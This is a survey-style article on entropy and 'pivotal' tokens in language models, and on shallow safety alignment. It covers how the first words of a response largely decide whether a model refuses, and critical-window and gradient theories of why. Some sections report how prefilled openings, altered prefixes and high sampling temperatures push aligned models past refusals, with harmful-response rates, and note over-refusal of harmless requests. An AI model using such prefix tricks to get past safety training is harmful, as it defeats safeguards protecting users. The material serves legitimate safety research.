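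For Llama models, the branching factor of the base model was usually two to five times that of the aligned model. The largest contrast was about 12 for the base model against 1.2 for the aligned model. The paper's abstract gives those figures for the start of the response, but an appendix gives them as averages over whole outputs, so it is unclear how much of the contrast occurs at the start. Alignment had a larger effect on the branching factor than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

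The size of the effect depends on the task and the sampling settings. On science questions with worked examples in the prompt and a temperature of 0.6, the branching factor was 1.31 for the base Llama-3-70B and 1.28 for its aligned version. Which training stage has the larger effect also varies. When one series of models wrote stories, training on example responses cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and training on ranked pairs then cut it only to 2.17. But in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, training on ranked pairs had the larger effect.

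The branching factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in both base and aligned models. It falls even when the prompt is a string of random tokens, so the cause can't just be that the model is getting closer to an answer. To find the cause, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a response with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued from its own text. A model's own text makes its next words more predictable, and alignment mainly determines how low the uncertainty starts and how fast it falls.

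Yang and colleagues interpret this narrowing as commitment to a path. As evidence, they cut responses at the 25th and 200th token, sampled new continuations, and saw accuracy fall sharply. That result is hard to interpret, because sampling a new continuation from the same model at the same settings is just another way to draw a response, so average accuracy should not change. If it fell, something else must have differed, such as the sampling settings or the choice of responses to cut.

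In a more direct test of the influence of individual tokens, the base Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, but whenever its most probable next token had a low probability, the much smaller aligned model Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these substitutions came early, and the branching factor of the rest of the response dropped, though more slowly on multiple-choice exam questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that the base model already contains predictable, assistant-like continuations, and that alignment steers it towards opening words such as "Sure" that lead to them.

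The experiment shows that a few words can reduce uncertainty about the text that follows. It doesn't show that style alone has this effect, because the aligned model could read the request and may have chosen the words for their content. It also didn't measure refusal or harm, and very predictable text could follow either "Sure" or "I cannot".

Yang and colleagues' sampling settings also hide rare alternatives. They used top-p sampling with p = 0.9 and computed entropy over only the tokens it kept. If an aligned model opens a refusal with "I" 95% of the time, only "I" remains and the measured entropy is zero, even if opening with "Sure" would have led the model to comply.

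### The uncertain fifth

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* is the best-known attempt to identify important tokens by entropy. Researchers at Alibaba and Tsinghua University had Qwen3-8B solve problems from two years of AIME and recorded the entropy at more than a million tokens. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01. Assuming natural logarithms, which are standard in such work, that is roughly the entropy of a choice between two options when one has a probability of 99.9%. Only 20% of tokens had an entropy above 0.672, which is close to that of a fair coin flip.

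The researchers then averaged the entropy of each frequent token over all its appearances. Words such as "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose" had the highest averages. Word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions had the lowest. The researchers called high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because, in their view, the choice of connecting word sets the direction of the text that follows.

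They tested this view by changing the temperature separately for tokens above and below the 0.672 threshold. Lowering the temperature of the uncertain tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering that of the others. Raising it did much less damage at the uncertain tokens than at the others, where it could produce nonsense. But this would probably happen even if the uncertain tokens had no special role in the reasoning, because lowering the temperature of a token with a 99.9% probability changes almost nothing, and raising it can only introduce errors.

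The main experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model writes many solutions, a program checks the answers, and training makes the tokens in correct solutions more likely and those in incorrect ones less likely. The researchers compared ordinary training with a version that updated the model only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The scores are averages over six sets of maths problems.

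| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Mean length, all tokens | Mean length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

The benefit grew with model size, and on AIME 2025 the largest model improved from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training on only the other 80% of tokens did much worse. The smallest model performed about equally well whether the share of tokens used was 10%, 20% or 50%. Training also left most of the pattern of uncertainty in place. After the 14-billion-parameter model was trained, 87% of the positions in the top fifth for uncertainty were the same as for the base model.

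Part of this result follows from how such training works. Using the raw scores u(w) from the softmax formula, with a temperature of 1, the effect of a token's own score on its log probability is

∂ log p(w) / ∂u(w) = 1 − p(w)

For a token with a probability of 99.9%, this is 0.001. Such tokens contribute almost nothing to an update, which explains why training on only the top fifth can produce most of the improvement, but not why it beat training on every token in the larger models. The researchers think it kept the models more exploratory, since overall entropy stayed higher than with 10%, 50% or all of the tokens. The responses also became much longer, and the extra room to reason may explain some of the gain.

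Outside the Qwen family, the evidence is thin. Llama-3.1-8B could solve only about 1% of the training problems, so the researchers first taught it with 10,000 solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Training on the top fifth of tokens still did better, but both versions scored so low on AIME that the researchers call the result less convincing. These experiments all concern which tokens are useful for learning maths, and a token can be useful for training without deciding the answer in any particular response.

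### Which tokens are uncertain

Later work also finds high entropy in only a minority of tokens, but disagrees about what those tokens do. In the rollouts examined in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026), about a quarter of tokens had high entropy. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) reports that the most frequent uncertain tokens in two other reasoning models included "so", "but" and "perhaps", which fits the idea that such tokens are forks. But they also included "the" and "that", which are not obvious places to change direction.

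*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports a sharper disagreement. It compares the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy to the 1% with the lowest probability (the highest surprisal). The low-probability group often included "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", while the high-entropy group was mostly line breaks and common mathematical terms such as "sqrt" and "times".

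The two groups can differ this much because low-entropy positions occasionally produce surprising tokens. If "Wait" has a probability of 2% and another token has nearly all the rest, "Wait" has a surprisal of 5.6 bits when it appears, but a search for high-entropy positions would miss it.

A word's average entropy also hides variation between its uses. According to *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), words with the same stem often appear among both the high-entropy and the low-entropy tokens, depending on context. A list of words with high average entropy therefore cannot reliably show where in a text the model is uncertain.

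*Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closest to counting how many uncertain tokens are real decisions. It separately labelled the tokens that serve to plan a solution. Most of these planning tokens were in the top 30% by entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens served planning. The rest often reflected choices of phrasing or calculation that left the strategy unchanged. Tokens count as planning because of what they mean, so a planning token may still have no effect on the final answer.

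Engineers who branch solutions at uncertain tokens have run into the same problem. *TreeAdv* (2026) describes a list of whitespace, formatting and bracket tokens at which its algorithm never branches, however high the entropy, because the alternatives rarely differ in meaning. The list saves compute, but it could also make the algorithm miss real forks, since Bigelow and colleagues found some at opening parentheses in their resampling experiments.

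### From high entropy to high influence

Part of the inference from entropy to influence is sound. As the bound I(T;O) ≤ H(T) shows, a token can't tell more about the outcome, on average, than its own entropy. For half of the tokens in the Qwen3-8B data, that limit is below 0.015 bits. A similar limit applies to each token the model actually writes. If p is the token's probability, then

KL(outcomes after the token ‖ outcomes before it) ≤ −log₂ p

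The right-hand side is the token's surprisal. Neither limit covers the effect of swapping in a different token.

An uncertain token may reveal little about the outcome, because a response contains far more uncertainty than the outcome does. The complete text determines whether the answer is correct or whether the model refused. By the chain rule for mutual information, the information each successive token adds about the outcome therefore sums, on average, to the outcome's entropy, which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome. In 1,000 tokens of reasoning like that of Qwen3-8B, the most uncertain fifth of the tokens has at least 190 bits of entropy. Nearly all of that entropy must concern something other than whether the answer is correct.

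The total is often even smaller for safety outcomes. If a model answers a request harmfully 5% of the time, all the tokens in its response together carry less than 0.3 bits of information about whether it is harmful.

The same sum limits how many large forks a response can have. A token that turns even odds into either 10% or 90%, with equal probability, carries 0.53 bits, so a response can have fewer than two such tokens on average. This supports the claim that strong influence is sparse on average, but the bit could also be spread in tiny amounts over hundreds of tokens. The calculation also doesn't show which uncertain tokens carry it.

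Finding out requires measuring entropy and influence at the same places, which few researchers have done. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, provide only indirect evidence, because they selected tokens by how much two models disagreed rather than by entropy. They trained a small Qwen3 model to match a larger one's next-token probabilities on text the small model wrote. Even after training levelled off, the two models persistently disagreed about 100 kinds of token, which made up a median of 18% of each response. Many were line breaks, digits and mathematical delimiters, but they also included "So" and "Wait", the sort of words other researchers call forks.

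Jiang and colleagues knocked out different kinds of token and measured the effect on the model's performance in maths. The persistent ones contributed almost nothing, which suggests that words that look like decision points may matter little to the result. But the experiment tested whole kinds of token, so it could miss individual positions that matter. If one "Wait" in fifty rescues a solution and the other 49 do nothing, the average effect will be very small.

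*Reasoning Pattern Matters* describes a way to test whether changing a single token changes the final answer. For each response, its algorithm takes the five positions with the highest entropy, tries three alternative tokens at each, and generates ten continuations from every alternative. A position counts as a fork if more than half of the continuations from any one alternative end in a different answer. In a model trained to judge whether two figures in financial reports refer to the same fact, the forks included "different" and "not", which come close to stating the answer. Because the method never tests positions where the model is confident, it can't show how many influential tokens an entropy search misses.

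Forking Paths Analysis has a milder form of the same limitation, since it tries only alternatives with a probability of at least 5%. Some of the forks it finds are at uncertain tokens. In one physics question, the outcome settled when the model began to write its numerical answer, giving "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%. That token is both uncertain and influential because it is part of the answer itself.

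None of these experiments measured safety. A suitable test would replace tokens at positions across the whole range of entropy, including those where the model is almost certain, and measure how often the response then refuses or causes harm. Maths results may not apply to safety, because a model solving a hard problem is often unsure of the answer, whereas developers train aligned models to be sure about refusing. The better that training works, the lower the entropy at the start of a refusal. A search for high-entropy tokens would then rank those opening words among the least important in the response, even if an attacker could make the response harmful by changing them.

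## The opening words of a refusal

Refusals tend to begin the same way. Qi and colleagues gave two aligned models the 330 harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". From results like these, they argued in a 2024 paper that safety training mainly changes a model's first few words and has little effect on what it would write after a different beginning. Later papers on pivotal tokens in safety usually build on this one, although both models are now old.

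### Giving a base model the start of a refusal

In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers gave the base versions of both models the first words of a refusal, let them continue, and had GPT-4 judge whether the results were harmful.

| Opening supplied | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful responses, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
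| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The aligned versions scored 0% and 2.1% without a supplied opening. With the longest opening, the Gemma base model did slightly better than its aligned version.

Since the model and the requests stayed the same, the supplied words must have caused the drop. But "I apologize, but I cannot" is already close to a refusal. "I apologize" can more easily continue into something else, and about one response in seven was still harmful after that opening. Much of the effect probably comes from the model finishing a sentence in the usual way, which Qi and colleagues say it would have learned in pretraining.

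The experiment also used only harmful requests, so it measured only one of the two error rates. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* measured both in 2026, on the base model Olmo-3-7B. The test set, XSTest, has 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The researchers sampled eight responses to each prompt.

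| Opening supplied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harmful-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 5.5% | 27.3% |
| "I'm sorry" | 99.4% | 89.1% | 0.1% |
| "Okay", one version | 38.3% | 9.2% | 42.4% |
| "Okay", another version | 81.9% | 4.2% | 0.2% |

The apology almost eliminated harmful responses, but it also made the model refuse nearly nine in ten harmless requests. So an apology can make a model refuse, but it doesn't help the model distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should answer. An aligned model has to make that distinction from the request by the time it picks its first word. Qi and colleagues wrote that a refusal opening makes an unaligned model "appear" safe, and these results support that wording.

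The two versions of "Okay" differ only in punctuation and whitespace, and they are more surprising because neither indicates a decision. After the safer version, Olmo usually discussed the request before responding, and its responses averaged about 600 tokens instead of 140. Its activations also stayed closer to those produced by reasoning text in its training data. Unlike the apology, the safer version lowered both error rates compared with using no opening.

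This result didn't carry over to two Qwen3 base models, where the version of "Okay" that made Olmo safer lowered the share of harmful requests they refused. Each model would therefore need its own list of safe and unsafe openings. Olmo's 56% refusal rate with no opening supplied also suggests that a recent base model may have been trained on many refusals. The researchers found documents containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI" in Olmo's training data.

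### Do newer models still open the same way?

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) found that seven aligned models, including the recent Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B, began most of their refusals with common openings. They compiled a list of refusal openings for each model, partly by searching its own refusals. Under greedy decoding, about 80% of Qwen2.5-7B's refusals began with a listed opening, and the share for each of the other six models was between 90% and 97%. This is an easier test than the one in 2024, since a tailored list matches more responses than two or three stock phrases do. The remaining refusals mostly deflected the request, pushed back against it or declined in less common words.

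Although models usually open a refusal with standard wording, they may not need to. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, trained base models on 256 safety examples mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions. In one version, each safety example opened with a standard refusal and then explained the problem with the request. In another, they deleted the refusal and kept only the explanation.

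Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of the harmful requests in one benchmark, whether it was trained on standard refusals or on explanations alone. In a second benchmark, it complied with 2% after training on standard refusals and 6% after training on explanations alone. The difference was much larger on XSTest's harmless prompts, where the model trained on standard refusals failed to help fully with 61%, compared with 29% for the model trained on explanations alone.

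Kim and Kim then put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every explanation, and the failure rate on those harmless prompts rose back to 56%. That phrase contains no refusal, so the problem seems to come largely from repeating one fixed opening across all the safety examples, which the model learns to associate with superficial features of the request, such as the word "kill". The study shows that a model can refuse harmful requests reliably without the standard refusal words. Early tokens may still matter, because an explanation that begins by calling something illegal already makes it fairly clear that the response will be a refusal.

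In models that reason before answering, the opening that matters may be the start of the thinking trace. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that, in a model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model's output, the first sentence of the trace largely determined whether the model refused. The researchers fixed that sentence and sampled 15 continuations. Two first sentences with nearly the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite outcomes. The researchers had expected the model to deliberate about refusing over many sentences, as it does when it works through a maths problem.

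### What KL divergence can and can't locate

The term "shallow safety alignment" is based largely on a plot by Qi and colleagues showing that the KL divergence between each aligned model and its base model was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

The researchers compared the two models on harmful answers written by a version of GPT-3.5 that no longer refused. At the first position nothing has been written yet, so the choice of text makes no difference. A few words later, both models are partway into a harmful answer that the aligned model would almost never have started. The low divergence there means that the aligned model continues such an answer much as the base model would. This fits a broader finding that safety often fails once a response opens with something other than a refusal. But the comparison doesn't directly measure where a refusal forms in the aligned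 model's own responses.

An extreme case that the paper describes makes the idea clear. The probability of a particular harmful response is

P(response) = P(first token) × P(rest | first token)

If training cuts the first factor to zero and leaves the second at 1, the model will never write that response by itself, even though its predictions after the first token have not changed.

Two models' probabilities can differ without affecting the outcome. Suppose a base model opens its refusals with "I cannot" 90% of the time and "I'm sorry" 10% of the time, and training swaps the two percentages. The divergence is about 2.5 bits, but the model refuses just as often. Now suppose that at some later position the base model has a 2% chance of writing a word that leads to harm, and training reduces this to 0.1%. The risk at that position falls by a factor of twenty, yet the divergence of the aligned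 model from the base model is only about 0.02 bits. A plot of divergence at each position would show a tall peak for the harmless change of phrasing and no visible peak for the reduction in risk.

Some of the measured divergence is a matter of style. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found that divergence declined similarly over the response in Llama-3 models, and that many of the words on which the models' predictions differed had no harmful meaning. But it compared the Llama-3.1 base model with the aligned version of Llama-3, an earlier release, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with alignment.

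The early peak can also move when the response format puts the decision later. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), a model writes an assessment before a token that states its decision. The divergence between the aligned and unaligned versions was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence from the base model that stays high throughout the response on safety prompts and very low on general ones. This comparison is useful because a change of style alone would probably show up on both. Even so, a high divergence late in a response doesn't prove that the late tokens keep it safe.

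A more convincing test combines KL divergence with a swap, as the Olmo researchers did for mathematics. They found that reinforcement learning had changed the model's choices mainly at the first two tokens. When the original base model continued from openings written by the trained model, it was about as accurate as the trained model. The equivalent for safety would have the base model continue from an aligned model's own first few tokens, for harmless as well as harmful requests. If both error rates matched the aligned model's, that would be strong evidence that nearly everything safety training added is in the opening. The 2024 experiment came close, but it used the same phrases for every request.

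### A fork where the model hardly hesitates

Research on mathematical reasoning describes forks as places where a model is unsure what to write next. At the start of a refusal, a model seems sure. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 harmful requests. Every refusal began with "I", and in 96% of them the next words were "cannot fulfill". Howard and colleagues got 91 refusals from Qwen2.5-7B on one set of harmful requests, and 87 of them began "I'm sorry, but I".

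Token probabilities are better evidence of a model's certainty than identical openings across requests, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token even when another is nearly as likely. In a demonstration in *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit for building and studying dialogue systems, "I" had an average probability of 0.95 as the first token after harmful requests. After harmless ones, the most likely first token was "Here", with an average probability of 0.26. Kim and Kim measured entropy and found that training on standard refusals lowered it at the first token, both for harmful requests and for harmless ones that resembled them.

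A search for high-entropy tokens would therefore be more likely to flag the first word of a recipe than the first word of a refusal. At least for requests that a model firmly refuses, the claim that refusal openings are pivotal conflicts with the claim that pivotal tokens are the uncertain ones. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), which uses entropy to choose where to correct a model's output, concedes that rules based on position may work for safety, though it finds entropy more useful across other goals.

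The low entropy continues after the opening. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected four models' responses to 1,000 attempts to get around their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals had an average entropy of 0.48 per token, compared with 1.16 for its harmful responses. The gap was smallest for Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.65 compared with 1.02. In all four models, refusals were more confident than harmful responses from the start.

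Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that models "know" when they should refuse. A more mundane explanation is that refusals are formulaic. A model trained on the same few sentences thousands of times will produce them with confidence whether or not they suit the request, which seems to be what happened with the over-refusals in Kim and Kim's experiment. Entropy also doesn't separate the two kinds of response very cleanly. The statistics in the paper imply that, if the two kinds were equally common, a single entropy threshold would sort them correctly at most 78% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 65% of the time for Llama-3.2-3B.

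The opening can still be pivotal in the sense that changing it would change whether the model refuses, but a word this predictable explains very little about why the model refuses in some of its ordinary responses and not in others.

### How often a model strays unaided

Supplying an opening shows how the model would continue from it, but not how often the model would write that opening itself. In the Olmo experiment, "Okay" was not among the 20 most likely openings for responses to harmful requests in either version of the model, and the researchers added it by hand. The 42.4% harmful-response rate therefore applies to an opening that Olmo seldom writes by itself.

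Howard and colleagues provide the best measurements of how often random sampling leads aligned models away from a refusal. They took the requests that each model refused under greedy decoding and sampled ten new responses to each. At a temperature of 1, between 3% and 17% of these requests, depending on the model, got at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal. At a temperature of 2, the range was 15% to 38%. These rates don't measure harmful responses, because some of the requests were harmless ones that the model had wrongly refused, and a response can avoid refusing without giving dangerous help.

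The failures are also unevenly spread. At a temperature of 1, about 5.5% of Qwen2.5-7B's samples were not coherent refusals. If every request had carried that same risk, about 43% of requests would have produced at least one such response in ten tries:

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.43

The actual figure was 17%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation predicts 12%, but the actual figure was 3%. A few of the failed samples may have been garbled text, which counts towards the first number and not the second, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large. Most of the refused requests seem nearly certain to be refused, while a minority are borderline. On the borderline requests, Qwen2.5-7B did not refuse in roughly three samples out of ten.

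This partly reconciles the two pictures. On a borderline request, the model may have a real chance of either refusing or complying, and some early token could then be both uncertain and influential. An average over all harmful requests would hide such cases among the many where the model opens with "I" and consistently refuses. To test this, researchers would need to measure first-token entropy and resample the outcome for each request separately.

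How many requests count as borderline depends on the test. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature. The verdict varied for 32% of the prompts, compared with the 3% that Howard and colleagues found for the same model. But the 32% also counts changes to and from partial compliance, and it includes prompts that the model didn't refuse under greedy decoding. Using a different judge model lowered the figure to 27%.

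A model can depart from its standard opening and still refuse. When Howard and colleagues sampled from Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 2, 43% of its responses to refused requests departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. About half of those, or a little over a fifth of all responses, no longer matched any refusal opening on the list. Yet 93% of responses on the same benchmark at the same temperature were still refusals. If the sampling settings were otherwise the same, at least two-thirds of the responses without a listed opening must have been refusals. A test that forces the model to begin by complying would not reveal these refusals.

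## Why a few tokens can settle the rest

When a base model's response to a dangerous request starts with "I apologize", the rest is usually a refusal. This can happen because the possible responses fall into a few kinds, and a word that is common in one kind and rare in another makes the second kind much less likely. Whether a few tokens are enough depends on how differently the kinds of response begin. It also depends on safety training, which may provide little incentive to change anything after the opening.

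### Cutting a response back

The theory began with image generators. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it. Features such as the background colour often appear during a short part of this process, called a critical window. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) derived bounds on when these windows occur, assuming the data consist of groups that each have a single, well-behaved peak. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) removed that assumption and extended the theory to language models.

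They treat everything a model might write as a mixture of modes. For a dangerous request there might be two, a safe mode and a harmful mode. Generating a response is then equivalent to picking a mode at random and drawing a response from it. This description fits any model's output, even though the model doesn't work this way, because one can sort all its possible responses by outcome and call each group a mode. The probability of the harmful mode given the text so far is then the chance that the response will end up harmful.

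The theory analyzes an experiment that removes the last t tokens of a response from the harmful mode and has the model write a new ending. If t is small, the new response will almost certainly be harmful too, but if t covers the whole response, the new one will be harmful only as often as the model's responses usually are. Somewhere between these values of t, the new response stops reliably falling in the harmful mode.

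### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 2 of the 2025 paper compares a group of modes S with a larger group L that contains it. It uses these symbols, in slightly simplified notation:

- p_S and p_L are the distributions of complete responses from the modes in S and in L.
- p_S(t), p_L(t) and p_out(t) are the distributions of the text that remains after cutting the last t tokens, for responses from S, from L and from the modes outside L.
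- q_S(t) is the distribution of complete responses when the full model continues from text drawn from p_S(t).
- W is the total probability of the modes outside L divided by that of the modes in L.
- TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.
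- ε is an error tolerance between 0 and 1.

Two cut lengths, both counted back from the end of the response, mark the range in which the theorem applies:

T_end = the smallest t for which TV(p_S(t), p_L(t)) ≤ ε

T_start = the largest t for which TV(p_L(t), p_out(t)) ≥ 1 − ε²

For every t from T_end to T_start,

TV(q_S(t), p_L) ≤ ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

Suppose S contains stories about brown cats, L contains stories about cats of any colour, and the other modes are about dogs. If the cut removes every sign of the cat's colour but leaves the word "cat", the regenerated stories will be about cats of any colour, with the colours in their usual proportions.

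The proof compares both sides with q_L(t), the distribution that results from cutting and regenerating responses from the whole of L:

TV(q_S(t), p_L) ≤ TV(q_S(t), q_L(t)) + TV(q_L(t), p_L)

The first term compares two sets of partial texts that the same model completes. Putting two distributions through the same random process can't move them further apart, so this term is no larger than TV(p_S(t), p_L(t)), which is at most ε once t reaches T_end.

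The second term can be nonzero only because the model completes each text using all the modes, including those outside L. This term is at most the average probability of those outside modes, given the remaining text. By Bayes' rule, that probability is small when text from L rarely resembles text from other modes, and the condition on T_start keeps it below ε × max(1, W)/√2. Adding the two terms gives the theorem.

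### Safe and harmful modes

Li and colleagues apply this to a model with one safe and one harmful mode. They assume that safe responses always begin with some form of refusal, so after k tokens the two modes hardly overlap. The critical window is then the first k tokens. If a harmful response is cut short but keeps at least its first k tokens, the new ending will almost always be harmful. If no tokens are kept, the model starts over and may refuse.

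To illustrate the effect of one token, suppose the harmful mode has a starting probability of 10% and the response begins with either "I" or "The".

| | "I" | "The" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the safe mode | 90% | 10% |
| Probability in the harmful mode | 1% | 99% |
| Overall probability | 81.1% | 18.9% |
| Probability of the harmful mode afterwards | about 0.1% | about 52% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule:

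P(harmful | "I") = (0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.001

P(harmful | "The") = (0.1 × 0.99) / (0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.52

A response that begins with "I" is almost certainly safe. One that begins with "The" is about as likely to be harmful as safe. Although 99% of harmful responses begin with "The", so do a tenth of safe responses, and safe responses are nine times as common.

"The" multiplies the odds of harm by 9.9. If the next two tokens each multiplied the odds by the same factor, the probability of harm would rise to 92% and then 99%. But if each token multiplied the odds by only 1.1, it would take 24 of them to match the effect of "The" alone. Bayes' rule is compatible with both a sudden decision and a gradual one.

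A language model keeps no hidden record of a chosen mode from one token to the next, apart from what it can recompute from the text. Inserting "The" by hand therefore changes the probability of harm exactly as much as sampling it at random, even though this calculation makes the first word look like a clue to a mode that was already set.

### How much the theorem guarantees

The theorem gives weak guarantees when harm is rare. If L is the harmful mode and harm has a probability of 10%, W is 9 and the bound is about 7.4ε. To guarantee a total variation distance below 0.05, the two modes would have to be at least 0.99995 apart after the cut. In the example, they are only 0.89 apart after the first token, which makes ε about 0.33 and the bound about 2.4. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so this bound is uninformative. A direct calculation, however, shows that a harmful response cut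 back to its first token and regenerated is harmful again about 52% of the time, compared with 10% if the cut removes that token too.

The bound is also vacuous when T_end is larger than T_start, which Li and colleagues acknowledge can happen. In that case, no cut removes the differences within L while keeping those between L and everything else. With only two modes, some cut always qualifies, but it may be one that removes nothing or one that removes everything, so the critical window could be the entire response.

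When applied to safety, the example's biggest weakness is its assumption that the two modes separate within a few tokens, which is the point in dispute. If they do separate that early, it follows almost immediately that those tokens decide the outcome. But the sampling results for Qwen2.5-7B suggest that models can open a response differently than usual and still refuse, so the two modes may overlap for longer than the example assumes.

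Another of the paper's examples shows that a window can be long. It models solving a maths problem as a random walk, in which a strong mode steps towards the answer with probability 0.5 + Δ and a weak mode with probability 0.5 − Δ. The width of the window is proportional to 1/Δ² and doesn't depend on the length of the response. But with Δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the window ends about 2,000 steps into the response, according to the paper's formula.

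The paper's measurements cover reasoning but not refusals. Three models answered 400 questions from each of seven maths and reasoning benchmarks. The researchers cut each response at several points and regenerated the rest 100 times from each point. They counted a critical window wherever the chance of getting the original answer again jumped by more than 50 percentage points between neighbouring cuts. On the MATH benchmark, 42% of responses from Llama-3.1-8B had such a jump, as did 30% from Phi-3 and 17% from Qwen-2.5-7B. Since the cuts were at fractions of the response, many tokens may have contributed to a jump between two of them.

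Responses with a window were less accurate, by up to 73 points for Llama on one benchmark. This is partly because of how a window is defined. The probability can rise by more than 50 points only if it starts below 50%, so a question that the model always answers the same way cannot produce a window.

The method of generation also affects the window's width. Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, studied models that refine a whole text in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. For random binary strings of length d, the window took up roughly 1/d of the process in models that fill in masked tokens, and roughly 1/√d in models that undo random substitutions or Gaussian noise. The strings had the same distribution in each case, so the text alone doesn't determine how narrow the window is.

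### Training rarely shows a way back

Critical windows would explain how an opening can settle a response, but not why safety training would leave the rest so easy to redirect. Qi and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary training contains few examples of a refusal after a harmful start. In imitation training, the model copies example responses, and people don't naturally write examples that begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own responses. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so training almost never penalises what comes after one.

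In the example above, 18.9% of responses begin with "The". Suppose training cuts this to 0.1% without changing what follows. Training will then have 189 times fewer chances to correct these responses, although 52% of them will still be harmful.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives a formula for where the training signal falls. Let h(t) be the expected harm given the first t tokens. Training changes the model's parameters θ by following a gradient, which shows how the expected harm would respond to small changes in each parameter. Position t contributes

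G(t) = E[Cov(h(t), ∇ log P(token t | earlier text))]

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ, the covariance is over the possible tokens at position t, and E averages over the earlier text that the model writes. If every possible token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing, even if the reward is very large.

To measure how much a position matters, Young defines its harm information:

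I(t) = E[(h(t) − h(t−1))²]

The harm information at all positions adds up to the variance of harm over complete responses. In the example, that variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the first token's harm information is about 0.042, or 47% of the total. The size of a position's gradient is at most proportional to the square root of its harm information, so positions that hardly affect the outcome get little direct training.

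Young concludes from this that standard training cannot produce deep alignment, however well it works. The proof requires the first k tokens to determine the harm completely, so that later positions contribute exactly zero. Real models don't meet this condition. Softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so even a firm refusal could in principle turn harmful. In real models, later positions make a small contribution.

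A contribution can be small because the outcome is already settled, or because the outcome is still open but only in text the model rarely writes. For example, the outcome is about as open as it can be after "The", but once the model rarely writes "The", those responses hardly affect the average. Qi and colleagues' argument concerns this second cause, which seems to reflect a lack of practice more than an inherent limit.

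Young also points out that all positions share the same parameters, so training on early tokens can change the model's predictions at later ones. According to the theory, such changes should not make the model better at returning to a refusal. Young proposes a test of this claim but reports no experiments.

### Autoregressive consistency

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) focuses instead on what the base model can already do. Once a response has begun as a refusal, a base model tends to continue it as one, a tendency the paper calls autoregressive consistency. The model therefore has little left to learn from the later words of an example refusal. The fall in branching factor over the course of a response is consistent with this explanation.

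Formally, a base model has this property if, for any small ε, there is a position after which it gives every next token in the training response a probability above 1 − ε. The argument then goes in four steps:

1. If one token has a probability above 1 − ε, changing the raw scores barely changes the probabilities. The matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the scores has a size below √(2ε), where size means the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
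2. If the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters has a size of at most C, the chain rule limits the derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the parameters to C√(2ε).
3. Imitation training minimises −log p for each token of the example response. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so a late token's contribution to the gradient is below C√(2ε)/(1 − ε).
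4. A small update therefore leaves the late probabilities close to 1, and the same reasoning applies to the next update with a slightly larger ε. With a low enough learning rate, the late predictions stay near those of the base model throughout training.

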